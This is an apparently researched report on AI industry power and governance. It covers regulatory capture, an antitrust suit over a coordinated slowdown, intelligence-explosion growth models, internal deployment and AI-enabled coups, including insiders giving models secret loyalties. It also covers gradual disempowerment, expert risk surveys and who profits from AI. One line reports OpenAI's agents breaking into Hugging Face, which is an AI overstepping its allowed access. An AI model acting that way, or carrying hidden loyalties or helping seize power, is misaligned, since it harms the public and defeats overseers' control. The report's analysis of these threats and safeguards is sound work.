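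So far the administration has asked the six companies to do more, and they bear the cost. The Accord puts no duties on smaller developers, so it does not shut them out. It might later do so if government agencies or large customers bought only from developers that had passed the same audits. An auditor's fee that is trivial for Google could be substantial for a start-up, and the six companies would then have a strong interest in how the standards were written.

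Voluntary promises can also make binding rules seem unnecessary. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that the commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023 could have this effect.

### The proposal to restrict Chinese models

The clearest recent proposal to exclude competitors came from Congress. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which are often cheaper than the leading closed ones. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

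A size exemption would make no difference, because the proposal would exclude Chinese models whatever their developers' revenue. It would hurt Chinese developers and American businesses that had to switch to more expensive models. American developers of both closed and open-weight models would probably gain customers. OpenAI had asked for something similar in March 2025, when it called the Chinese developer DeepSeek "state-controlled" and suggested restrictions on Chinese models.

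The chairs gave security reasons, including that the models could take years to remove once American companies depend on them. Those reasons could be valid even though OpenAI would profit. Limits on sensitive infrastructure are also much narrower than a general ban, which would do more to protect American developers' prices. The document makes recommendations and has not changed the law.

### Do safety warnings serve the leading developers?

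In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. The Baptists were people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if the government protected a small group of suppliers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation against the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Both accusers had interests too, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and Meta was giving away its models. For this reason, Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere.

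Other critics distrust regulators more generally. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a new technology entrench established companies, which have the money and motivation to influence those laws. He would rely mostly on general laws against fraud and other harms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central AI regulator might serve professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine. Those professions would be trying to limit a competitor, as the railways in Stigler's example tried to limit trucks.

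Safety advocates reply that a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Many prominent warnings also come from people who do not run AI companies, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The advocates' main state bills set high thresholds, and California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

The lobbying record supports this reply more than the accusation. If the leading developers were using safety laws to exclude competitors, they should have welcomed SB 1047 or asked for lower thresholds to cover more of their rivals, but most of them tried to stop it. Anthropic is the main exception, but the laws it supported exempted small companies.

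The accusation is still a reasonable warning about licensing, because a regulator that must approve every powerful model could protect existing developers even if the people who proposed it were sincere. The danger also depends on details that can change after a law passes, such as who sits on the licensing board and how long it takes to decide.

Much more of the evidence concerns lobbying for weaker rules. Wei and colleagues found that many companies that supported AI regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Both leaders and challengers do this lobbying. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral. He then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company.

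Developers often justify weaker rules by pointing to China. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". He replies that a lead in AI lasts only months, so a country that gives up safety rules to gain speed takes on a lasting risk for a brief advantage. Such lobbying is regulatory capture by Wei and colleagues' definition if it produces rules that leave the public badly protected. But weaker rules usually make it easier for new companies to enter the market, because they too avoid the costs of complying.

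### The antitrust dispute over slowing development

Under a doctrine that the US Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, companies can generally lobby for a law that hurts their competitors without breaking antitrust law. AI developers can therefore ask Congress to slow down the whole industry, but they may break antitrust law if they privately agree to slow down together, for example by releasing fewer products.

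Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development.

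The subscribers will probably need more than the public statements, because American courts require evidence of an agreement, and competitors who share a worry can say similar things without agreeing to anything. But the subscribers' economic concern is plausible. A joint delay could save each developer a lot of money on training while customers kept paying the same price for older models.

A delay would not necessarily shut out other companies. If only four developers agreed to slow down, their competitors would have time to catch up, which is one reason the four might prefer a law that applied to everyone. Such a law could preserve their lead unless it let companies that were behind continue until they reached the same level.

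The scope of any waiver therefore matters. Developers can share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model without reducing what they offer customers, but an agreement on when to train or release the next model directly limits competition, even if its purpose is safety. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could clarify which safety discussions are lawful, but it would not protect developers from a private lawsuit like the subscribers'.

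## How control of advanced AI could become control of a society

A developer that wants a favourable law still needs legislators to pass it, courts to apply it and voters to put up with it. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could free the people who control it from this dependence. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily language models help users who want to shift power, cites a three-part definition of extreme power concentration: acquiring power, disempowering others and entrenching the result.

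Control of advanced AI could become control of a society through deliberate seizure, as in a coup, or through gradual drift that nobody plans. In a drift, companies and governments hand more and more work to AI because each decision saves money or time, and ordinary people lose influence in the process. A rule that stops one person from commanding an automated army might prevent a seizure, but it would not prevent drift.

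### A small lead that widens

Competitors usually catch up with the leader in a technology, or stay close enough to limit what it can do. Whether they could do so with AI depends partly on the mathematics of growth. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.1 and the follower has 1.0. If each grows in proportion to its present level, growth is exponential:

dx/dt = x

The leader then stays exactly 10% ahead. But better AI might also speed up the research that produces the next AI, and growth would then be faster than exponential. A simple version is:

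dx/dt = x²

From a starting level x₀, this gives:

x = x₀ ÷ (1 − x₀t)

| Time, t | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

By t = 0.9 the leader is eleven times as capable as the follower, although both follow the same rule. The equation can hold only for a while, because it gives the leader infinite capability at about t = 0.91.

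The follower's delay, however, stays the same. The follower takes 0.09 units of time to reach the leader's starting level and is still 0.09 units behind at the end of the table, but by then the leader makes far more progress in that time. If AI progress became ten times faster and the best open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones by about four months, the gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

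MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the same point with another formula in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In their example, two economies grow as e^(t²), with one a unit of time behind the other. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as its rival's when the rival is at t = 1, and about 150 times as large when the rival is at t = 2. They add that a lead can also widen under ordinary growth if the rates differ. If the American economy had grown by 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020, instead of about 3%, it would have been roughly the size of Germany's by the end.

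These examples assume that rivals learn nothing from each other. In practice, followers copy the leader, hire its staff and buy its products, which shortens their lag. A leader that wanted to increase its advantage would therefore have a reason to keep its best models to itself.

### Could AI research speed up that much?

Growth could become faster than exponential in this way only if AI did most of the research on AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Chan and Winter wrote it with colleagues including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They define an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less.

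Much of the debate concerns r, the returns to research effort. Each improvement in AI in effect adds more and better researchers, but new ideas also become harder to find. If r is below 1, the second effect is larger and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at the same rate. If r is above 1, progress accelerates and a lead could widen as it does in the table.

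Chan and colleagues cite a study by Ho and Whitfill that used historical data to estimate r in three areas of AI research. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 18 months.

Several things could slow or prevent such an explosion. Researchers need computer chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. The limited data available suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if those experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they must. Training runs can also take three months or more. Progress may be slower in biology, where a model may have to wait for laboratory results, than in mathematics and programming, where it can check its own attempts within seconds.

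Automation is already advancing quickly. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

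There is strong evidence that AI is taking over research work, but little good evidence on how much this will speed up progress. The estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all the research. Even a short speed-up could matter, though, if whoever was ahead used it to gain an advantage that rivals could not reverse.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this possibility in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

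A leader in AI would have to turn its advantage into economic or military power before others could respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might buy up scarce minerals before others saw their importance, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or build huge solar farms at sea or in space, where the law is unclear. It might also use temporary political influence to write rules that protected its position.

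Military dominance would be harder to achieve. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say it would require an extremely fast jump in military capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement. The AI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that protects nuclear states from attack. A rival that saw the advantage coming might attack data centres or chip factories to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that a race for superintelligence could start a war between great powers before anyone had won.

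Physical limits also make a sudden jump less likely. Even a superhuman weapons designer would need factories, materials and time for tests. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation might keep technological progress fairly slow. But they give cyberattacks, which depend much less on new factories, as an example of where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

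The best current reason to doubt that one company could gain such an advantage is that its strongest competitors are only months behind. But a delay of months would matter much more if progress accelerated. Competition also does little to restrain a government with authority over all the companies, and the five leading developers all belong to American companies.

### Models that only the developer can use

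A developer has its newest model before its customers do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines "internal deployment" as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The paper predicts that developers will keep more of their best models internal, in some cases permanently. Such models could do the work of AI researchers, a developer's scarcest and most valuable staff. Withholding a model also prevents competitors from training on its answers.

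Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at roughly today's running costs, one developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier developers now employ thousands. Internal models may also lack restrictions that the public versions have, and a few employees may have access that their colleagues do not.

Stix and colleagues worry that a company could build up economic and political power in this way before anyone outside noticed. Outsiders learn of some internal events late, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

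California's SB 53 touches on internal use, but Chan and colleagues say existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal AI research or do not specify what developers must measure. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they supervise those models.

The step from having a secret model to having power over a country is the hardest to believe, because governments can investigate a company, tax it, prosecute its managers or cut off its electricity. A frontier data centre is difficult to hide, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from other companies. Two state attorneys general got OpenAI to change its restructuring plans without a trial.

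These powers help only if officials know what is happening and are willing to act. Chan and colleagues fear that people with secret access to very capable systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. A government might hesitate to confront a company it relied on for defence. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilians could lose control of AI used by the state, points out that AI can make a state more capable while leaving its leaders dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. If the state took over the models, power would pass from the company to the government of the day, and the public might be no safer.

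Stix and colleagues recommend that developers limit who may use internal models and for what purposes, set up a board to oversee their use, and tell selected government agencies what the models can do. At OpenAI, the Foundation's existing Safety and Security Committee might serve as that board. Its power to halt a release would not apply to a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so the committee would have to rely on its broader right to approve safety and security measures.

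### Replacing the people rulers depend on

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order, leak a plan or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this check would disappear if AI could do these jobs and always obeyed the ruler. A leader with an obedient automated army could suppress an uprising without persuading any soldiers to take part.

OpenAI's board faced a smaller version of this check in November 2023, when the staff threatened to resign. If AI had been able to do most of their work, the directors could have ignored the threat. A chief executive with such AI could also ignore staff who objected to a dangerous order.

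*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three sources of danger. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Insiders could give systems secret loyalties that their users did not know about. A small group could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks. Heads of state, military officers or executives of AI companies could attempt such a coup.

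A plot of this sort would first require people to trust AI a great deal. A model cannot replace an army until the army has bought it and put it in charge of weapons, and many officers would have good reason to resist. Until then, even a plotter with a very capable model would need human helpers, any of whom might expose the plan. The same would be true of courts, tax offices and police forces. The danger grows if governments adopt AI in these roles for ordinary reasons, such as cost or competition with other countries, and a leader who wants to misuse it later comes to power.

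A leader who controls advanced AI might never need a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research showing that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders expand their own power than because someone overthrows the government. Such a leader could replace independent officials with obedient software, one agency at a time. This might take years, but it would still be a deliberate seizure of power because someone intended the result.

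Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers and governments train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that auditors check the systems for secret loyalties. They also propose that more than one group have access to the most capable models, and that no single person control a large part of a country's military AI. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, also propose that governments publish information about how their AI systems should behave, buy AI tools that help legislatures and courts check the executive, and give citizens' groups access to systems that can detect and document abuses.

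Some developers already have rules of this kind. According to *PowerBench*, Anthropic's policies prohibit help with the illegitimate concentration of power, and OpenAI's prohibit help with eroding civic participation. Models may not apply these principles consistently. *PowerBench* cites an experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which eight models favoured democratic values and leaders, but became more favourable towards authoritarian figures when the researchers wrote to them in Mandarin. The experiment measured the models' stated attitudes and did not test whether they would help an authoritarian ruler.

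Training a model to refuse harmful requests protects the public from the developer's customers better than from the developer, whose leaders can have the model retrained, so dividing control becomes more important. States have long guarded against coups by splitting their armed forces into separate commands, and they could do the same with military AI. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that division helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Three systems from three suppliers would offer little protection if one official could give orders to all of them.

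### When governments no longer need their citizens

Ordinary people could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) builds on the idea of the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with worse institutions. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its people or keep them content than one funded by taxes on their work. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect once it can replace most human labour, because governments would then be funded by taxes on AI companies, which would need few workers.

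Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's work and spending. A general strike that halved those taxes would cost it 40% of its revenue. If automation reduced those taxes to $10 billion and AI companies paid the other $90 billion, a strike that halved them would cost the government only 5%.

Most rich countries are still far from that position. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether revenue in other countries starts to resemble that of the oil states. They also mention OpenAI's plan to remove its profit caps, limits that would have mattered most if AGI came to dominate the economy.

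People often object that customers will always want human teachers, nurses and artists. Drago and Laine accept that demand for teachers would remain, but ask who would pay for the schools. A state educates children partly because educated adults produce more and pay more tax, and the state would lose that return.

Norway is the most important counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen, and the country is both rich and democratic. But Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's strong democracies, which would already have working courts, elections and tax offices when revenue from AI arrived.

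Some autocracies have also shared their wealth, usually because they feared a revolt. Several Gulf monarchies, Oman in particular, built welfare states for this reason. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect opposition early and use drones against an uprising. Oil states also have a reason to develop other industries, because their oil will run out. A government living off AI would not have that reason to invest in its people, since AI will not run out.

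The weakest step in the argument is from a government's incentives to its behaviour. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work but do vote. If people kept the vote, they could use it to demand a share of the wealth from AI. Drago and Laine acknowledge that culture and institutions are powerful, but reply that economic incentives shape societies in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who linked changes in social values to the moves from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Those changes took generations. At that pace voters would have time to act, but they might not if AI replaced workers much faster.

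### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from governments to the economy and culture. It argues that these systems serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for work has accounted for about 60% of its output for more than a century. If AI did the work, people would have less money to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

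Each change would make the others harder to resist. AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws would let them grow further. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to a faster competitor. Some effects could begin before AI could do a job, because employers and students would stop investing in skills they expected to become worthless.

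Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might still live well on dividends or government payments, but they would have little say over how the economy developed. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people would struggle to afford basic goods even though the economy was very rich.

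Drago and Laine mostly expect a small group of people to end up with power, at least for a while, but Kulveit and colleagues think that even owners and officials might lose it. An executive who cannot follow thousands of automated decisions a minute may approve them all, and would then control the company only in name. If this is right, sharing ownership of AI more widely would not be enough, because the new owners would have the same problem.

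### Resistance, slow adoption and the way back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this leave out organised opposition. He finds that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down. People who lose jobs or influence can form unions, start parties, boycott products or demand new laws, and earlier technologies provoked all of these responses. He also thinks that expecting very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

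The objection is fair, but the opposition could still lose. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Economic growth could hide the loss of influence, and any company or country that held back would risk falling behind. Social conflict could make things worse if frightened voters gave a leader emergency powers.

Slow adoption of AI would help more against a seizure of power than against drift. A plotter could succeed only once AI controlled a large part of the state's forces, so years of delay would give legislators time to divide that control. Drift is already gradual. Slowing it further would give people longer to respond, but it may never produce the crisis that makes them act.

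*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the gradual route into stages. People transfer important decisions to AI, so they lose meaningful influence, and then they lose any realistic way to regain it. Only the last stage makes the loss permanent, and the paper stresses that evidence for one stage is not evidence for the next. A city that lets AI run its benefits office has not lost control if the council can overrule the system, change supplier or go back to human staff, but it has lost much more if nobody there still knows how to do the work. There is currently plenty of evidence that people are delegating work to AI, but very little evidence that they would be unable to take it back.

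### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked specialists how much harm AI might cause, including through what they call power centralisation. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited 272 specialists in AI and its risks from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

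The experts considered 24 risks and rated severity only for those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, then assuming that both would make practical, cost-effective efforts. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks.

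| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 18.0% figure is 12.1% to 24.8%. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. They expected safeguards to do less about it than about competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers to release unsafe systems to stay ahead. One expert said that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, so their advantage reinforces itself.

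These probabilities are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The experts also disagreed widely about power centralisation, since there are no past cases from which to calculate how often it happens.

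The 18% figure is for a category that covered both the concentration of power and the unfair distribution of benefits, so it is not an estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally serious. An expert who expected a few companies to become very rich at other people's expense could have given the same answer as one who expected a dictatorship.

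## Who has gained from AI so far: owners, users, workers and countries

AI has made a small number of people extremely rich on paper, though they have turned only part of that wealth into cash. Users have gained a useful tool that is often free, and its value to them does not appear in any accounts. The evidence that workers and most countries have gained is more mixed.

### Owners

In March 2026, investors bought about a seventh of OpenAI at a share price that valued the whole company at $852 billion. If all the owners had tried to sell at once, they would have received much less.

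Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). The stake is about 3.5% of the company and worth nearly thirty times the $1 billion he had written about in his private notes in 2017. Sam Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly but has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares, a little over 1% of the company at the time.

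The developers have reported large losses. The Register calculated from Microsoft's accounts that OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion in the three months to September 2025. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the same six months.

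The difference comes mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a lender paid $1 billion for a note and can now exchange it for shares worth $5 billion, the company records a $4 billion loss without paying anyone, and the lender has gained $4 billion on paper. Most of Anthropic's loss therefore reflects its investors' paper gains. Its operating loss in the third quarter, which leaves out the notes, was $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

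Future costs are a better reason to doubt the paper fortunes. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had in hand. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's own projections.

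Large technology companies own much of the rest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports the stakes the two companies would hold after Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Their shares would generally carry no votes, while a company owned by the founders would have 50.1% of the votes. Amazon and Google also earn money by renting computers to Anthropic.

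Ordinary investors have had fewer chances to buy shares. Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI* that SpaceX listed in June 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus in October and OpenAI expects to follow in 2027. A listing lets the public share in later gains, but the share price already includes the earlier ones.

### Executives' stakes in OpenAI's business partners

Altman has also invested in companies that deal with OpenAI. A document shown at the trial in Musk's lawsuit listed nine of them, in which his holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that these holdings included $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs.

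Private investors had valued Helion, which has no revenue, at $5.4 billion. According to press reports cited by the House Oversight Committee (2026), Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion. If the value of Altman's own stake rose in proportion, it would be worth about $11 billion. The investment could have added more than $9 billion to the paper wealth of OpenAI's chief executive.

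Other directors and executives have outside interests. Brockman holds shares in Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras, and owned the Cerebras shares while OpenAI was discussing buying the company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026). In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share of the Altman family's investment office, then worth $10 million. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* adds that the director Adam D'Angelo has a stake in Cerebras and that OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI.

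OpenAI says it knew about these interests and managed them. Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent", according to *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*, a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Infinity Compliance. Altman said he had recused himself from the decision on a 2024 agreement to buy energy from Helion. Taylor promised in 2024 to do the same wherever OpenAI's business overlapped with Sierra's (Fortune, 2024).

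Recusal is less reassuring when the person with the interest suggested the deal, and Altman testified that in late 2022 he had asked the board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it. His $3.2 million stake in Cerebras, however, is too small to explain a computing contract worth at least $10 billion. The House committee asked OpenAI in May for its conflict-of-interest policies, and ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, to examine the matter before OpenAI's listing. The committee's chairman had supported Musk's work in government, but the documents and testimony are evidence whatever his motives.

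### What the OpenAI Foundation has given away

The OpenAI Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Its tax filing valued its interests in OpenAI at $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. That total included $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The nonprofit had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025.

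The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of its assets. Nearly all of that went to 208 American community groups, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Don Howard, who heads another California foundation, called the sum "embarrassingly small" in the Chronicle of Philanthropy. OpenAI's nonprofit had granted less in 2024, $7.6 million according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

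Grants have since increased. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. In October the Foundation announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits, which it describes in *Supporting Communities* (2026).

In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to two causes, which Taylor described as curing diseases and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. He gave no deadline. OpenAI has said that only part of the first $1 billion counts towards the $25 billion, so even at $1 billion a year the Foundation would need more than 25 years to meet the commitment. American private foundations must generally spend about 5% of their assets each year. That would be more than $8 billion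 for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is a public charity, so the rule does not apply.

The OpenAI Foundation has good reasons for a slow start. It describes its team as "still small", and it cannot pay grants with unsold shares. To raise $25 billion, it would have had to sell about 18% of the shares it held at the end of 2025. A stock market listing would make selling easier, and the foundation would keep its power to appoint OpenAI's directors even if it sold shares.

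### Users and falling prices

Users gain when AI becomes cheaper or better. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $7.70 in a year and 59 cents in two. Many customers' bills will not fall, because they move to newer models and use them more.

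OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Many people use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice. Most ChatGPT users do not pay for it.

Economists measure this kind of benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They asked Americans how much money they would need to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, and about 82 million adults were regular users:

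$98 × 12 months × 82 million ≈ $97 billion a year

The leading developers' American revenue from these products in 2024 was about $7 billion, so users gained far more than the developers took in. The estimate of users' gains is rough, because people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The question also covered all generative AI, so the estimate does not show how much people would miss ChatGPT if they could switch to Gemini.

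### Workers

AI can make people more productive without raising their pay. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, the agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced agents improved most.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) examined whether chatbots had affected pay. It linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teaching, accounting and software development, to official records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the study found no significant change in earnings or recorded hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

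The most worrying evidence concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing, and pay had changed little. They controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a general hiring freeze, but could not fully rule out other reasons for hiring fewer junior programmers in particular, such as overhiring during the pandemic.

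Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory reported in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) that unemployment had not systematically risen among the workers most exposed to AI, though they saw tentative signs that hiring of young workers had slowed. Both can be true because a graduate who isn't hired may take a different job or stay in education without becoming unemployed.

This research mostly concerns the chatbots and early coding tools of 2023 to 2025. Agents can now do much longer tasks, so small effects in the past are weak evidence about the next few years. Use is also still far from universal. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of American employees used AI at work every day.

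Labour's share of income is the part of an economy's output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. For American businesses outside farming, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. It had been above 60% around 2000, and most of the fall happened before ChatGPT existed, though AI may be adding to it.

### Countries

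Investment is much more concentrated than use. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted $109.1 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. The Chinese figure leaves out much state spending. Epoch AI found in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked was in the United States and 15% in China.

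Yet Americans are not the heaviest users. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with about 28% in the United States. The average was 24.7% in richer countries and 14.1% in poorer ones. These estimates rely heavily on data from Microsoft's own products, but they suggest that a country can get much of the benefit of using AI without having a frontier developer. It gets far less of the profit, unless it buys shares, as Gulf investors have, or supplies the hardware. Taiwan's economy grew by more than 7% in 2025, largely because of exports of chips and servers for AI.

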